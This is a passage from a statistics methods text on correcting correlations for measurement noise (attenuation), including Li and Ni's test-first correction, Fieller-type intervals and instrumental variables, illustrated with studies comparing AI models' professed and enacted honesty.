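An obvious remedy is to estimate the reliabilities from different runs than the correlation. This prevents an unlucky run from affecting both, but Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true correlation) is still infinite, even if the calculation leaves out every case with a negative reliability. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

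1. The squared corrected correlation is the squared observed correlation divided by both reliabilities. The second reliability is below 1, so dividing by it can only make the result larger. It is enough to show that dividing by the first reliability gives an infinite average.
2. The estimate of the first reliability has some chance of landing in any narrow interval just above zero, and that chance is at least proportional to the interval's width.
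3. Estimates between .01 and .1 are therefore roughly ten times as likely as estimates between .001 and .01. But dividing by the smaller estimates gives results about ten times as large, so both ranges contribute about the same amount to the average.
4. The same is true of the range from .0001 to .001, and of every smaller one. There are infinitely many such ranges, and their contributions add up to infinity.

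These steps are the same with separate runs, and the proof doesn't require normally distributed noise. In practice, the problem shrinks as the number of units grows, because reliability estimates near zero quickly become rare if the true reliability is well above zero.

Limiting corrected correlations to between −1 and 1 makes the error finite, but leaves many estimates at exactly −1 or 1. In simulations with 50 units, reliabilities of .20 and a true correlation of .40, the mean squared error was .52 with this limit and .12 for the uncorrected correlation.

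### Testing the reliabilities first

Li and Ni's own method corrects only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then corrects cautiously:

1. Calculate the observed correlation, preferably from different runs than the reliabilities.
2. For each measure, divide the between-unit mean square by the within-unit mean square. An F-test at the 10% level shows whether this ratio is larger than noise alone would plausibly produce.
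3. If either measure fails, return the uncorrected correlation and label it "declined".
4. If both pass, replace each estimated reliability with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true reliability exceeds only 10% of the time. A larger reliability means a smaller correction.
5. Check whether a unit's noise depends strongly on its average score. If it does, calculate a second bound by resampling the units, and use the larger one.
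6. If the correlation uses a different number of repetitions than the reliabilities, adjust the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
7. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the bounds, and limit the result to between −1 and 1.

If the noise is normally distributed, then in at least 80% of studies the result is no farther from zero than a correction with the true reliabilities would be. This guarantee limits overcorrection but doesn't ensure accuracy, since leaving the correlation uncorrected would always meet it. The method also assumes that no repetition shifts all the units together. For dilemmas, the researcher would first have to subtract each dilemma's average and adjust the test slightly.

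Suppose she estimated the reliabilities of the two honesty designs from three repetitions of each measure on 25 models. A measure passes the test only if its estimated reliability is above about .35. In the noisy design, the dilemmas' reliability of .20 is too low to pass, so the method returns .30, labeled "declined". In the precise design, the upper bounds on the two reliabilities are .96 and .90, and the corrected correlation is .32 instead of .34.

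With these numbers of models and repetitions, the method can multiply a correlation by at most about 1.67, so it would raise an observed .30 to no more than .50, even if the correct value were .77.

Li and Ni tested the method on simulated data with a true correlation of .40, three repetitions and a reliability of .20 for each measure. Noise this severe should reduce the observed correlation to about .08.

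| Units | Simulated studies in which the method declined | Mean squared error, uncorrected | Mean squared error, Li and Ni's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | .16 | .16 |
| 50 | 87% | .12 | .12 |
| 100 | 75% | .11 | .11 |
| 500 | 12% | .105 | .048 |

With 500 units, the method reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from .32 to .22. With 50 or fewer, it usually leaves the correlation unchanged, so it is no more accurate than making no correction.

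This is a serious limitation for research on stated and enacted values, where a comparison may cover 25 models or 16 values. With 16 values and three repetitions, a measure needs an estimated reliability above about .41 to pass. Even then, the correction may help little. In simulations with 50 units and reliabilities of .50, it reduced the mean squared error only from .060 to .055. Researchers can seldom find hundreds of comparable models, so adding wordings and dilemmas is usually more useful than choosing a better formula, because it raises the reliabilities and leaves less to correct.

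A declined correction is also easy to misread as evidence of a gap, but it means that a gap can't be distinguished from noise in the data. When the true correlation was .80 and there were 50 units, the method declined in 86% of simulated studies, and its typical error was about .65. Someone who took the returned values at face value would see almost no agreement between measures whose true scores agreed closely.

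The correction was more useful for the image scores when Li and Ni pooled all 50,000 training images. They took the two scores from different training runs and the reliabilities from two other runs. The correction raised the observed correlation from .64 to .88. Spearman's ordinary correction gave between .89 and .98, depending on which runs each number came from, so with enough units the choice of method made only a modest difference.

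### Intervals for corrected values

The interval from −.28 to 1.59 for the noisy honesty design was too narrow because it treated the reliabilities as known. A *Fieller-type interval* also allows for uncertainty in the denominator. It contains every true correlation compatible with both the observed correlation and the estimated reliabilities. If the denominator could plausibly be zero, the interval excludes hardly any correlations and may cover the whole range from −1 to 1.

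In Li and Ni's simulations, 90% intervals of this type contained the true correlation at least 95% of the time. But with reliabilities of .20, their average width was about 1.9 out of a possible 2. An interval that wide is little help in estimating the correlation, but it shows readers that a corrected .77 from noisy data could easily have been −.20.

### Other estimators

Another way to remove noise is to use only covariances between different repetitions. For example, the researcher might have two judges each score every model's self-descriptions and conduct, then pair judge A's self-description scores with judge B's conduct scores, and vice versa. If the judges' errors are unrelated to each other, only the true scores contribute to these covariances. Likewise, the covariance between the two judges' scores on the same measure gives the true variance of that measure.

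This removes the errors that one judge introduces into both measures, but it still divides by an estimated variance that may be near zero. In Li and Ni's simulations with reliabilities of .20 and at most 50 units, the corrected correlation was undefined or outside the possible range in 48% to 68% of cases. With 50 units, its mean squared error was .31 after they limited it to between −1 and 1. With 500 units, the error was .08, which was better than with no correction but worse than with their own method.

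Latent-variable models treat general professed honesty and general honest conduct as two unobserved quantities, and estimate their correlation and the reliabilities of the measures together from all the individual scores. The researcher can add terms for judges, wordings or sessions that affect both measures. A hierarchical Bayesian version rules out impossible correlations and negative variances, and its interval for the correlation includes the uncertainty about the reliabilities.

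But ruling out impossible values doesn't supply the missing information. Li and Ni tested a simpler Bayesian method, which averages the corrected correlation over many plausible reliabilities. With 50 units and reliabilities of .20, its mean squared error was .47, nearly four times that of the uncorrected correlation. A full hierarchical model could be more accurate because it can also use prior information about the correlation itself. But with 25 models and noisy measures, the answer would depend heavily on the prior, so the researcher should show how the answer changes under different assumptions.

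Economists more often use *instrumental variables*. Suppose the researcher wants the slope that relates enacted honesty to stated honesty, and she has two independent questionnaire scores for each model. The ordinary slope is the covariance between the first questionnaire and conduct, divided by the variance of the first questionnaire. Error inflates that variance, so the slope is too small. She can use the second questionnaire as an instrument for the first:

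> corrected slope = covariance of second questionnaire and conduct ÷ covariance of second questionnaire and first questionnaire

The two questionnaires share only the true scores, so error no longer inflates the slope's denominator. With a true variance of 1, an error variance of .25 and a covariance with conduct of .50, the ordinary slope is .50 ÷ 1.25 = .40, and the corrected slope is .50 ÷ 1 = .50. Noise in the conduct scores makes the slope less precise but doesn't shrink it. She would also need duplicate measures of conduct to get a correlation instead of a slope.

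Which questionnaire serves as the instrument is arbitrary, so Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) proposed using each measure as an instrument for the other and combining the results. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) applied this method to scores that two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, gave to occupations. In a regression with 53,837 observations, the coefficient rose from .080 to .100. The noise estimated from the two models' disagreement would account for a rise only to .091, about half the increase. The calculation also assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models from the same developer.

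Researchers who have more than two measures can test some of these assumptions. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) studied how far people assume that an AI shares their own preferences, and used people's choices in related tasks as instruments for one another. The corrected estimates were larger than the uncorrected ones in every case. In a task about dividing money, each decision had three instruments, so the researchers could test whether the instruments produced compatible estimates. With one exception, the tests found no conflict. Such a test can't detect an error that all the instruments share.

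Instrumental variables use much the same information as the correction for attenuation. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) shows that, for standardized measures, correcting a slope with the correlation between two duplicates is equivalent to a suitably adjusted instrumental-variable estimate. Both methods require independent errors that average to zero, and both give an unstable slope when the covariance in the denominator is near zero. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) concludes that estimates with a single instrument should be trouble-free in ordinary economic data if reliability is reasonably high, a condition that dilemmas with a reliability of .20 do not meet.

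### What a corrected value describes

One objection to the correction is that it describes a test nobody can run, since it would require giving a model infinitely many wordings and dilemmas. A company using one questionnaire score to predict how models will rank on the dilemmas should expect the observed correlation of .30. Reporting the corrected value of .77 would make the questionnaire sound far more useful than it is.

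The observed correlation shows how well one set of scores predicts another, while the corrected correlation estimates how strongly the models' general tendency to claim honesty is related to their general tendency to act honestly. Someone who wants to know whether models describe themselves accurately needs the corrected correlation, since the observed .30 could be low only because the researcher used too few dilemmas.

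The company might also ask a third question, which is how well this particular questionnaire predicts honest conduct in general. It should then use a one-sided correction, only for noise in the enacted measure, because it will be using the questionnaire as it is, including its noise.

| Question | Correct for noise in | Reliabilities .76 and .20 | Reliabilities .93 and .83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well do these questionnaire scores predict scores on these dilemmas? | Neither | .30 | .30 |
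| How well do these questionnaire scores predict honest conduct in general? | Enacted measure | .67 | .33 |
| How closely does professed honesty track honest conduct in general? | Both | .77 | .34 |

The formula can also predict the observed correlation from the true one. In this example, a single run of one new dilemma has a reliability of about .14. If the true correlation is .34 and the questionnaire's reliability is .93, the questionnaire should correlate at only about .12 with the models' replies to that dilemma. This is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust a model in one important situation.

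The reply is weaker under Mischel and Shoda's view, because the correction treats a model's stable response to each type of situation as noise. Counting those responses as true variance would raise the reliability and lower the corrected correlation, so the researcher has to state which behavior the correlation refers to.

Publishing the numbers used in a correction lets readers adapt it to the question they care about. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of AI judges, reports the observed correlations, reliabilities and panel sizes beside the corrected values. A reader who disagrees about what counts as noise can replace one of the reliabilities and recalculate.
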